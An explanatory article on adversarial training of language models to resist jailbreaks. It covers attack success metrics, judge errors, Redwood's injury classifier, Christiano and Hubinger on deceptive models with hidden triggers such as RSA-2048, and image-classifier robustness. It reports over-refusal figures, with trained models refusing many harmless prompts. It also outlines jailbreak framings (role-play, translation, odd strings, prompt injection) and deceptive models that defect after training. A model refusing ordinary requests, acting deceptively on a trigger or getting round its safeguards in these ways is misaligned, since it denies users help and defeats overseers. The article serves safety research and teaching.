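# Training language models on worst-case adversarial prompts to make them safer

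## What does training on worst-case prompts involve?

Training on worst-case prompts is usually called *adversarial training*. The developer searches for wordings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, pairs each with a safe response, and trains the model further on the pairs. Companies train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or with ruining someone's reputation, but the refusals depend heavily on wording. A model that refuses a plainly worded request may answer the same request when it is written as a scene in a play or followed by a string of odd characters. Adversarial training is one way to close these gaps.

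One round of the procedure runs like this:

1. Take a harmful request that the model ought to decline.
2. Search for a wording of it that makes the model comply. The text that a model receives is a prompt. An input that someone chose or optimised to draw out a forbidden response is an *adversarial prompt*, and whatever produces such prompts, be it a person, a program or another language model, is an *attack generator*.
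3. Attach the response that the model should have given.
4. Adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the safe response becomes more probable after that prompt.
5. Search again, this time against the adjusted model. The old wording has probably stopped working, but others may still work.

The *target model* is the model under attack. No search covers every possible string of text, so the *worst-case prompt* is the prompt on which the target model does worst among those the search can reach. Specialists call step 2 the inner maximisation and step 4 the outer minimisation, after a min-max formula in image recognition research.

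### Tokens, probabilities and training

Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one to come next. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. So the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a compliant answer on another.

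Step 4 can use any of three standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and a finished response, then adjusts the weights to make each token of that response more probable. Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Safety fine-tuning* is further training, by any of these methods, that aims to make an already capable model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

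In the supervised case, the safety loss measures how badly the model does on a prompt. It equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the safe response. The loss is near zero when the model is almost sure to respond safely, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

### One request through the loop

X stands for something a developer wants the model never to explain. All refusals count as a single response, so each prompt has one refusal probability and the arithmetic stays short. All figures in this table are invented.

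| Prompt | Refusal probability before the update | Refusal probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for X | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Request for X inside a short story | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Wording A, which the first search finds | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Wording B, which the second search finds | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Harmless question in the style of wording A | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The plain request has a loss of 0.01, so there is little to correct. Wording A has a loss of 1.61, the highest the first search can find, and the developer trains on it, which lowers its loss to 0.03. The second search then finds wording B, which the update barely affected and which still has a loss of 0.80. The developer trains on wording B in the next round.

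The last row shows the drawback of this training. The model now refuses the harmless question six times as often because it looks like wording A, even though nobody used that question to attack the model. This is called *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests, especially ones that resemble attacks.

The invented figures are plausible. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran roughly one turn of the loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with public weights. They took 5,000 adversarial prompts from an existing collection, drew 64 responses to each, and used a vote of three classifiers to decide whether each response was harmful. The model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts and always failed on 5. The other 2,388 each produced both harmful and safe responses, so the researchers could use the model's own safe responses to correct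 its failures. They trained on the half with the highest failure rates. On separate test prompts from the same collection, harmful responses fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. Refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%.

The search ranked only existing prompts, and did so only once. A full version would generate new wordings and search again after the model was updated.

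### What counts as a successful attack

An adversarial prompt of this kind is commonly called a *jailbreak*. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes it as a harmful request inside a framing, such as role-play or a hypothetical, that gets past the model's refusal training without changing the request's intent. In the formal definition from *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a transformation T turns a harmful prompt P into a disguised prompt T(P), and the attack succeeds if the model's response to T(P) fulfils the intent of P.

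A *judge* is a classifier or model that labels a response as harmful, safe or a refusal. In the survey's definition, the judge compares the response with the original request. It is not given the disguised version, because the disguise may have changed the text too much for a comparison to work.

Judges of whether an attack succeeded sometimes disagree widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the response back. A judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases scored this attack as successful in 96.0% of cases. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the responses were put it at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one target model,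 they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

Even a fairly accurate judge can give misleading failure rates. If a share α of a model's responses is harmful, and the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful responses and a share FPR of the safe ones, the expected measured failure rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to construct a case in which two systems both fail exactly half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are still 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge wrongly flags more responses than it misses for the first system and misses more than it wrongly flags for the second. In adversarial training, such errors can affect both training and evaluation, since a judge often selects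 the training prompts as well as grading the finished model.

### One attempt or many

Results are usually summarized by the *attack success rate*, which has two easily confused meanings. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as the proportion of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreak studies instead report the proportion of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, and a study may allow many attempts at each request.

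The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt does. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, this chance is about 10% for 10 attempts, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392, even though the model is equally robust in each case.

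Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two attacks. An attack that only varied the model's sampling settings scored 89%, while a sophisticated search over prompt text scored 31%. But the first attack had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one, so the comparison cannot show which attack is better.

The formula is limited because attackers learn from unsuccessful attempts, so attempts are often not independent, and because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose two models both fail on 1% of attempts, averaged over 100 requests. The first fails 1% of the time on every request, while the second always fails on one request and never on the other 99. After 90 attempts at each request, the first model has failed at least once on about 60 requests and the second on one. Converting an average failure rate per attempt into a rate per request therefore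 requires knowing how the failures are spread across requests.

Measurements on real models bear this out. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, with no disguise at all, to Llama 2-7B-Chat. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, their language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. (Some inflation is likely, as a judge that errs occasionally has 100 chances to do so.)

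OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the target reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. The attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. The drop from 84% to 0.05% doesn't measure improvement, because the first figure is a share of scenarios and the second a share of attempts, and the targets and tasks also differed. If each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker making a thousand attempts would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

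### What the method is not

*Red teaming* is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *STAR* (2024) adopts an industry definition of it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products". Red teaming may produce a success rate for the attacks, or only proof that some bad behaviour is possible, and it can end there without changing the model's weights. Adversarial training requires the same search but then uses the results to train the model.

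Ordinary refusal training also changes the model's weights, but it can use a list of prompts compiled beforehand. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, for instance, uses 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark with ready-made jailbroken versions of each. The list stays the same as the model changes, so once the model handles every prompt on it, further training on the list does little, even if a new search would find more failures within minutes. The distinction isn't always clear in practice. Gupta and colleagues started from a fixed list but chose which prompts to use based on the target model's own failures.

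Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act: on the incoming prompt, in the standing instructions that precede a conversation, in the weights through fine-tuning, during the generation of the response, or on the finished output. Only fine-tuning changes the model itself. It adds little overhead per query afterwards, but a developer has to repeat it for every new model. Developers can combine these defences. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), one security update to the company's browser agent combined a newly adversarially trained model with stronger safeguards around it. The company keeps training updated versions against its best automated attacker, prioritising attacks that succeed against the current version.

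### Early history

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red teaming" to American military simulations of the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used a version of the training loop in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They built a classifier to detect offensive messages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They retrained the classifier on those messages and sent it back to the workers. Over three rounds of 1,000 messages each, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 1.6.

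The researchers also trained a comparison classifier on the same number of offensive messages, which workers had written without trying to fool a classifier. On test messages from the adversarial rounds, it scored 41.8 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. The adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6. On ordinary offensive messages, the comparison classifier did better, 88.0 to 83.7. The gains from adversarial training also did not fully carry over to a new kind of attack. When workers could place their remarks inside a conversation, where a sentence that is harmless on its own can be offensive, their score against the best classifier rose back to 2.89. Dinan and colleagues tested only a detector and left the application to models that write text for future work.

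Human attackers are slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a language model. It wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion weights replied, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 failures, or 3.7%. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40% but made the questions less varied. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them because the attacker had learned to repeat one successful approach. Later that year, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an account of its own attempts to find, measure and reduce harmful outputs, along with 38,961 attacks for others to study.

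Perez and colleagues proposed ways to fix the chatbot, such as removing examples from its training data, but their experiments were about finding failures. Later work combines the automated search for failures with retraining. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) alternates between updating an attacking model and a defending model. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red alongside a set of defender models, then used GPT‑Red's attacks in training GPT‑5.6.

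## Why train on the worst prompts instead of typical ones?

A developer could skip the search and train on a random sample of the prompts people actually send. That would be cheaper, and the training prompts would resemble the ones the model meets in use. The argument for searching anyway has five premises:

1. Failures are rare on typical prompts, so a random sample contains few or none.
2. Attackers choose their prompts, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use can be common in an attack.
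3. A single failure can be very costly.
4. The search finds the failures that matter.
5. Training on those failures improves the model's behaviour on other prompts too.

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to care about rare failures, but they are equally good reasons to filter the model's output or monitor its users. The case for adversarial training in particular depends on premises 4 and 5, which have weaker support.

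### How often a random sample contains a failure

Suppose one typical prompt in 100,000 makes the model fail. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 prompts contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 typical prompts. A developer who tests it on 10,000 of them has about a 90% chance of finding nothing to correct, and would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A service that handles 10 million prompts a day would produce about 100 failures a day. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, give the rule of thumb that a sample of n inputs is bad at detecting probabilities below 1/n.

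A model that behaves acceptably on every input in a large sample can still be likely to fail at least once in deployment. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) considered a model that has behaved acceptably on all m training inputs and then receives n more in deployment. If all the inputs come independently from the same source, and every failure rate is assumed equally likely before any testing, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is n/(m + n + 1). After 10,000 inputs without a failure, that chance is about 1% for the next 100 inputs, 50% for the next 10,000 and 99% for the next million. Hubinger called the assumption about failure rates conservative, since serious failures may be rarer than it implies.

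Developers can sometimes forecast failures that they haven't seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assigns each query an elicitation probability, the chance that it draws out the unwanted behaviour, and reports that the risk from the highest-risk queries grows predictably with the number of queries. A small set of queries can therefore be used to estimate the risk in a larger one. Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 queries, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000. But a forecast doesn't supply the failing prompts that a developer needs for training.

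The argument for searching assumes that the model rarely fails, and it gets stronger as the model gets safer. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues attacked gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the questions their language model generated. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 questions would contain about 370 failures, and a developer could train on those without searching for others.

### Attackers and the cost of a failure

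A failure rate on typical prompts is only informative if people send typical prompts. Suppose again that one typical prompt in 100,000 causes a failure, but that one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak copied from a forum that works half the time. The jailbreak then causes five failures per 100,000 prompts, about five times as many as the typical prompts do. If it appeared this week, a sample of last month's prompts won't contain it. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* makes the general point that rare failures can become much more likely when the inputs change.

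A developer's search for the worst prompts helps only to the extent that it finds the ones other people would find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that users may search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the developer used for adversarial training. Users with no bad intentions may also come across inputs that nobody considered.

The harm from one failure depends on what the model produced. Ten insults in a million conversations may be tolerable, in which case average performance is a reasonable measure. But giving out working instructions for a weapon even once may cause serious harm. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes settings in which a system must do its ordinary job well and also avoid even a single catastrophic failure.

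The safety loss doesn't measure how severe a harmful response is, so a search for the highest loss will rank a prompt that always produces a cruel joke above one that produces weapon instructions a third of the time. Developers can restrict the search to serious requests or have a judge score severity. Otherwise, the search may find many failures that hardly matter.

### How strongly a failing prompt changes the model

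Training adjusts the model's weights according to the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the weights change. Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each option. Treat all refusals as one option, with logit z and probability p. Then

L = −ln(p) and dL/dz = −(1 − p).

The gradient on the refusal logit therefore has size 1 − p. A prompt that the model refuses with probability 0.99 gives a gradient of size 0.01, while one that it refuses with probability 0.3 gives a gradient of size 0.7, which is 70 times as large. If a batch contains 999 prompts of the first kind and one of the second, that one prompt supplies only about 7% of the total signal. A batch of 1,000 prompts of the second kind would give about 65 times as much signal as the mixed batch.

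The same formula weakens the case for finding the very worst prompt. The gradient on the logit can't exceed 1, so a prompt the model refuses only 1% of the time gives a gradient of 0.99, about 1.4 times as large as one it refuses 30% of the time. Most of the gain comes from replacing prompts the model already handles with prompts on which it fails. A long search for an even worse prompt adds little to the size of the update, though it may uncover a different weakness.

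A large gradient also doesn't guarantee that the model learns something useful. The factor of 70 applies to the logit, and the change in the weights also depends on how each weight affects that logit. A real refusal also has many tokens, each with its own probability. After a strong update on a prompt with odd characters, the loss on that prompt would fall whether the model had learned to refuse harmful requests more reliably or just to refuse anything with odd characters.

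### Christiano, Hubinger and failures that no search can reach

Much of the argument for worst-case training came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2018, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance wouldn't make powerful systems safe, because a system that failed rarely, or only in unfamiliar situations, might still do irreversible damage. One of his proposals was to train an adversary to look for inputs that cause catastrophes, then train the system on any it finds.

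Christiano mainly wanted to rule out cases where a system competently pursues the wrong goal, and was willing to tolerate some cases where it was merely confused. Hubinger, whom Christiano mentored in this work, used Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour, which allows honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting. Christiano hoped that a requirement this modest wouldn't make a hard training problem much harder.

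He also saw the obvious difficulty that some failures will remain however hard the developer searches. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. The outside world is much larger than any training run, so it will produce kinds of failure the developer never found.

Extra computing power helps with failures like these, but a model could also fail on inputs that nobody is able to construct. Hubinger discusses an example of Christiano's that uses RSA-2048, a published number whose two large prime factors nobody knows. In the example, a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check for them by multiplying two numbers, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to write the prompt. The model would therefore pass every test, but it could misbehave years later if somebody published the factors.

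The example is contrived, though Hubinger points out that even the date might help a model tell training from deployment. His main concern was *deceptive* models, which behave well in training because they intend to act differently afterwards. Anthropic researchers later planted simple triggers in models for the Sleeper Agents experiments.

The limit is less severe for ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers also have to write the prompt. A developer who searches as well as they do has a reasonable chance of finding the same prompts. A deceptive model, however, can be triggered by events, without anyone writing a prompt.

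Christiano's proposed solution was to let the adversary describe an input without producing it. Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" even though nobody can write down the factors themselves. A good model must be able to pass on every description the method uses, and the adversary must be able to easily find one on which a bad model fails. "An input that makes the model want to kill everyone" doesn't work because the description includes the failure, so no model could pass.

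Hubinger replaced a strict rule about permitted descriptions with a weighting. For each description, the overseer estimates how likely a matching situation is to arise in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave in it, then multiplies the two. A far-fetched description therefore gets little weight. The overseer can't run the model on a description, so it has to estimate the chance of misbehavior from the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the proposal has little chance of working without much better tools for understanding those internals.

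Christiano also suggested letting the adversary change some of the model's internal computation directly. The adversary then doesn't need the factors, because it can put the model into the state that reading them would produce. But its power has to be limited, because with enough control over the internals it could make any model misbehave. According to *Latent Adversarial Training*, ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs with a large loss, while the relaxed version searches over distributions of inputs or other more general objects.

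The Alignment Research Center has worked on a related approach: estimating how likely a model is to fail without having to find an input that makes it fail. Suppose a catastrophic output requires 20 internal conditions to hold at once, and each holds 1% of the time. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small for sampling to detect. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until such an estimate is acceptably small. In tests Hilton reported on language models with one to four layers, however, methods that use the model's internals did worse than importance sampling, which draws extra inputs from the regions where failures are likely and then corrects for the oversampling.

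### The Redwood Research experiment

Christiano also proposed an experiment with ordinary adversarial training, which uses real inputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results in 2022. Ziegler and colleagues built a system to read three sentences of a story and add one more without introducing any new physical injury to a character. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a separate classifier with 304 million weights rejected those it scored as injurious. The researchers trained only the classifier on adversarial examples. They defined a catastrophe as an injurious sentence that the classifier let through.

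Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets, about 10% of which described an injury. They then collected adversarial examples in three ways. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, trying to describe an injury while keeping the classifier's score below 0.05. GPT-3 paraphrased handwritten examples, which added 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. The researchers trained a new classifier after each stage and kept the number of training snippets constant, so a larger dataset couldn't explain any improvement.

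They measured robustness by how long contractors needed to find a new failure. The table gives average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three stages | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time needed to break the classifier, both by hand and with the tool. But the tool nearly cancelled this gain, because breaking the trained classifier with it took only about six minutes longer than breaking the untrained one by hand.

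Some evidence suggested that the training generalized to other examples. The final classifier resisted attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses seem to have been mostly old ones that training had missed. But all these attacks came from contractors using the same tool, so the comparison is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a different kind of attack.

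The researchers found no improvement on ordinary snippets. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, and the adversarially trained versions missed 2 or 3. With so few misses, even a test set of 100,033 snippets was too small to show which classifier was best. Much of the reliability came from a very strict cut-off. The classifiers rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which excluded roughly a quarter of harmless snippets. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could generate another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much more annoying to use.

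A few months later, the team wrote in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its original blog post had been "too positive". It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text in which someone was injured, and it had fallen well short. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the failure rate on random samples or eliminated the most blatant failures. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tools to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

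Some of the trouble came from the contractors' instructions. The team had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, which led them to write borderline cases, such as a vague reference to somebody's throat having been slit the day before. The classifier saw few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries, so it's not surprising that it kept missing them. This is a problem for premise 4, because thousands of successful attacks can still leave out the failures that developers most want to fix.

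The team's other suspicion concerned premise 5. Many contractors had found simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools. Redwood Research suspected that much of the apparent gain arose because the classifier had learned to flag telltale signs of these attacks, and that it had not necessarily become more robust elsewhere. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to try new tactics.

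Neither problem proves that adversarial training can't work. The classifiers were small and didn't learn the adversarial examples well. At an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the classifier marked more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although human labellers had judged most of them injurious. The team thought poor training choices could explain its results and remained enthusiastic about the method, but concluded that robustness in difficult settings wouldn't come easily. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) was more pessimistic, judging that adversarial robustness research as a whole had made only modest progress despite a great deal of attention.

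### Could the worst prompts be too strange to be useful?

Redwood's worry about telltale signs also applies more generally, because a search that selects prompts only for high loss may find ones that no person would write. The model can then lower its loss by refusing strange-looking text, while learning almost nothing about harmful requests in plausible language. If so, the model would learn more from a smaller number of realistic failures.

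The objection has some force, but attackers don't have to write natural text either. If a string of odd characters gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, that vulnerability is worth fixing. The value of the fix depends on whether it also works against other strings, or against attacks that don't use odd strings.

Dinan and colleagues' work on offensive messages gives a little support to each side. A classifier trained on adversarial examples did much better against people trying to fool it than one trained on ordinary examples, but slightly worse on everyone else's messages.

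A researcher could settle this for language models by training two copies of the same model on equal numbers of prompts that make it fail, paired with equally good safe responses. One copy would get the worst prompts that a search can find, and the other would get failures drawn at random from real use. The researcher would then test both on new failures from real use, attacks from generators not used in training, and harmless prompts. The objection would be wrong if the copy trained on the worst prompts did better on real failures and unfamiliar attacks without refusing more harmless requests, and right if it did better only against the generator used in training. Researchers have run partial versions of this test, comparing the hardest half of a prompt collection with a random half, and likely adversarial prompts with unlikely ones.

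Even if realistic failures made better training data, collecting them would still be impractical. If one typical prompt in 100,000 causes a failure, finding 1,000 failures by random sampling means running and judging about 100 million prompts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would mix those 1,000 failures with about a million false alarms.

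## How far does the analogy with image recognition hold?

The training procedure carries over from images to prompts with few changes, but the attacks carry over much less well. Researchers who work on images usually let the attacker change each pixel by up to a small, fixed amount, which gives the search clear limits and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Prompts have no comparable limit. The image experiments are still useful because they revealed several ways adversarial training can look successful while the model stays easy to fool.

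### How tiny changes fool a classifier

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of pixel values and computes a score for each possible label. An *adversarial image* is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets the label wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such images exist because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's scores.

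A simple image classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results, with a positive total meaning "cat" and a negative one meaning "dog". Suppose the image has 1,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, but together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.003 = 3.0. An image of a cat that scored 2 now scores −1, so the classifier labels it "dog". In general, with n pixels, weights of average size m and a limit of ε per pixel, the score can move by εmn.

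Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by about √1,000 × 0.003 ≈ 0.09, roughly a thirtieth as much as adversarial changes do, so random noise is a poor substitute for a search. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their attack made an ordinary network misread 89.4% of the digits. Networks trained on images with random noise still misread 86.2% under attack with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, while a network trained on adversarial images misread 17.9%.

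*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation for real networks. If that explanation were right, a network would behave almost linearly around each image, but the measurements showed more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The cat example shows how tiny changes can add up, but an attack that assumes a straight line can fail because real networks curve.

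### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- x is an image and y is its correct label.
- δ is the perturbation, a list of small amounts to add to the pixels.
- S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. It usually contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, which researchers call an L∞ limit.
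- L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
- max_δ∈S picks the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. This is the inner maximisation.
- E_(x,y)∼D averages the result over images drawn from a source D.
- min_θ looks for the weights θ that make this average as low as possible. This is the outer minimisation.

The formula takes the worst case over perturbations of each image but averages over the images, so a classifier could do well on it and still fail badly on a few unusual images.

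The formula is attractive because of what a low value would prove. If the highest loss in S is near zero, then no allowed perturbation fools the classifier, including ones that nobody has thought of. In practice, though, a search finds some perturbation δ′, which may not be the worst:

L(θ, x + δ′, y) ≤ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y).

A low loss at δ′ can therefore mean that the classifier is robust or that the search was poor. Training lowers the loss at δ′, but it can do so without lowering the worst-case loss.

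The outer step is less of a problem. Once the search has found a perturbation, the developer updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, as with an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the search finds the true maximum. Neural networks don't quite meet those conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

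### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the *fast gradient sign method*, which needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on the linear cat classifier, but in a nonlinear network the gradient may not predict well how the loss changes over a step that large.

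*Projected gradient descent* takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, it may change by at most 8, and the step size is 2. The search starts at a random allowed value, say 105, moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If changes in the other pixels have made a lower value better, the next step goes to 106. The one-step method would have jumped from 100 to 92 or 108.

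Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps to train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The best adversarially trained classifier in the experiment still mislabelled more than half of the photographs under the 20-step attack.

They also checked whether the search was likely to be missing perturbations with a much higher loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The runs ended in many different places but reached very similar losses. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though they couldn't rule out a few isolated perturbations with a far higher loss.

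### What carries over to language models

The same two nested problems appear when a developer trains a language model to refuse. If r is a harmful request and T is a way of rewording it, the goal becomes

min_θ E_r [ max_T −ln p_θ(safe response | T(r)) ].

The quantity in brackets is the safety loss on the worst rewording. The inequality also holds for language models, so if the developer's search finds no prompt that makes the model behave unsafely, the model may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

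Developers also have to regenerate the attacks as the model changes. In the cat example, the best perturbation depends on the sign of every weight. If training flips some of those signs, part of the old perturbation starts to help the classifier, and an attacker only needs to compute a new one. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore kept producing new adversarial images from the current network. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report in *Fast is better than free* that using an N-step search to find these attacks makes training about N times slower. On their hardware, training took 69 minutes with seven steps and 12 minutes with one.

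Training for robustness often makes a model somewhat worse on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% after adversarial training could reach 95.2% with ordinary training. But Goodfellow and colleagues' training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits, cutting the error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. Digits are an easy task, though, and a network needs spare capacity to fit the more complicated boundaries that robustness requires. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against strong attacks, some gave every image the same label. A language model that did the equivalent would refuse everything. Gupta and colleagues' model showed a milder form of this problem, refusing 32% of ordinary harmless prompts.

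### Collapse under a weak search

One-step attacks take so much less compute than multi-step attacks that researchers kept trying to train with them, but this training could fail badly. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, then tested them with a 50-step attack restarted from ten random points.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the test attack |
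|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from the original image, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step from a random point, with double-length steps | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called the collapse to zero *catastrophic overfitting*. It happens suddenly during training, and measuring accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal it. The classifiers that scored 0% and 44% under attack were almost equally accurate on unaltered images. Early stopping helped because the researchers kept testing the classifier with a stronger attack and stopped training when its accuracy under that attack fell.

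Wong and colleagues suggested that a random starting point helps so much because one step from the original image changes each pixel by the full limit or not at all, so the classifier never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations. A random start reduces their average length, and the straight-line assumption behind the one-step attack is more accurate over short distances.

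The second explanation predicts trouble with larger perturbations, and it occurred. At twice the usual limit, accuracy under attack was 22.24% with a random start, compared with 30.65% with a ten-step search. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training images to about the 70th, but didn't prevent it.

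Wong and colleagues concluded that developers can train on weak attacks as long as they test on strong ones. The later results make training on weak attacks look risky, since a setting that works for a short training run may fail in a longer one. Testing on strong attacks is still good advice. A developer who trains a language model with a generator that needs little compute could periodically test the model with a stronger, different one, which would at least reveal a collapse early enough to stop training.

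### When training weakens the attack instead of the weakness

A classifier can also defeat the attack it is trained against by making that attack worse at finding its errors. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined a large classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained against one-step attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many classes. Under the one-step attack, an ordinary classifier mislabelled 69.6% of images and the trained one 26.6%. The trained classifier seemed to resist the attack very well, since it mislabelled 22.0% of images even without one.

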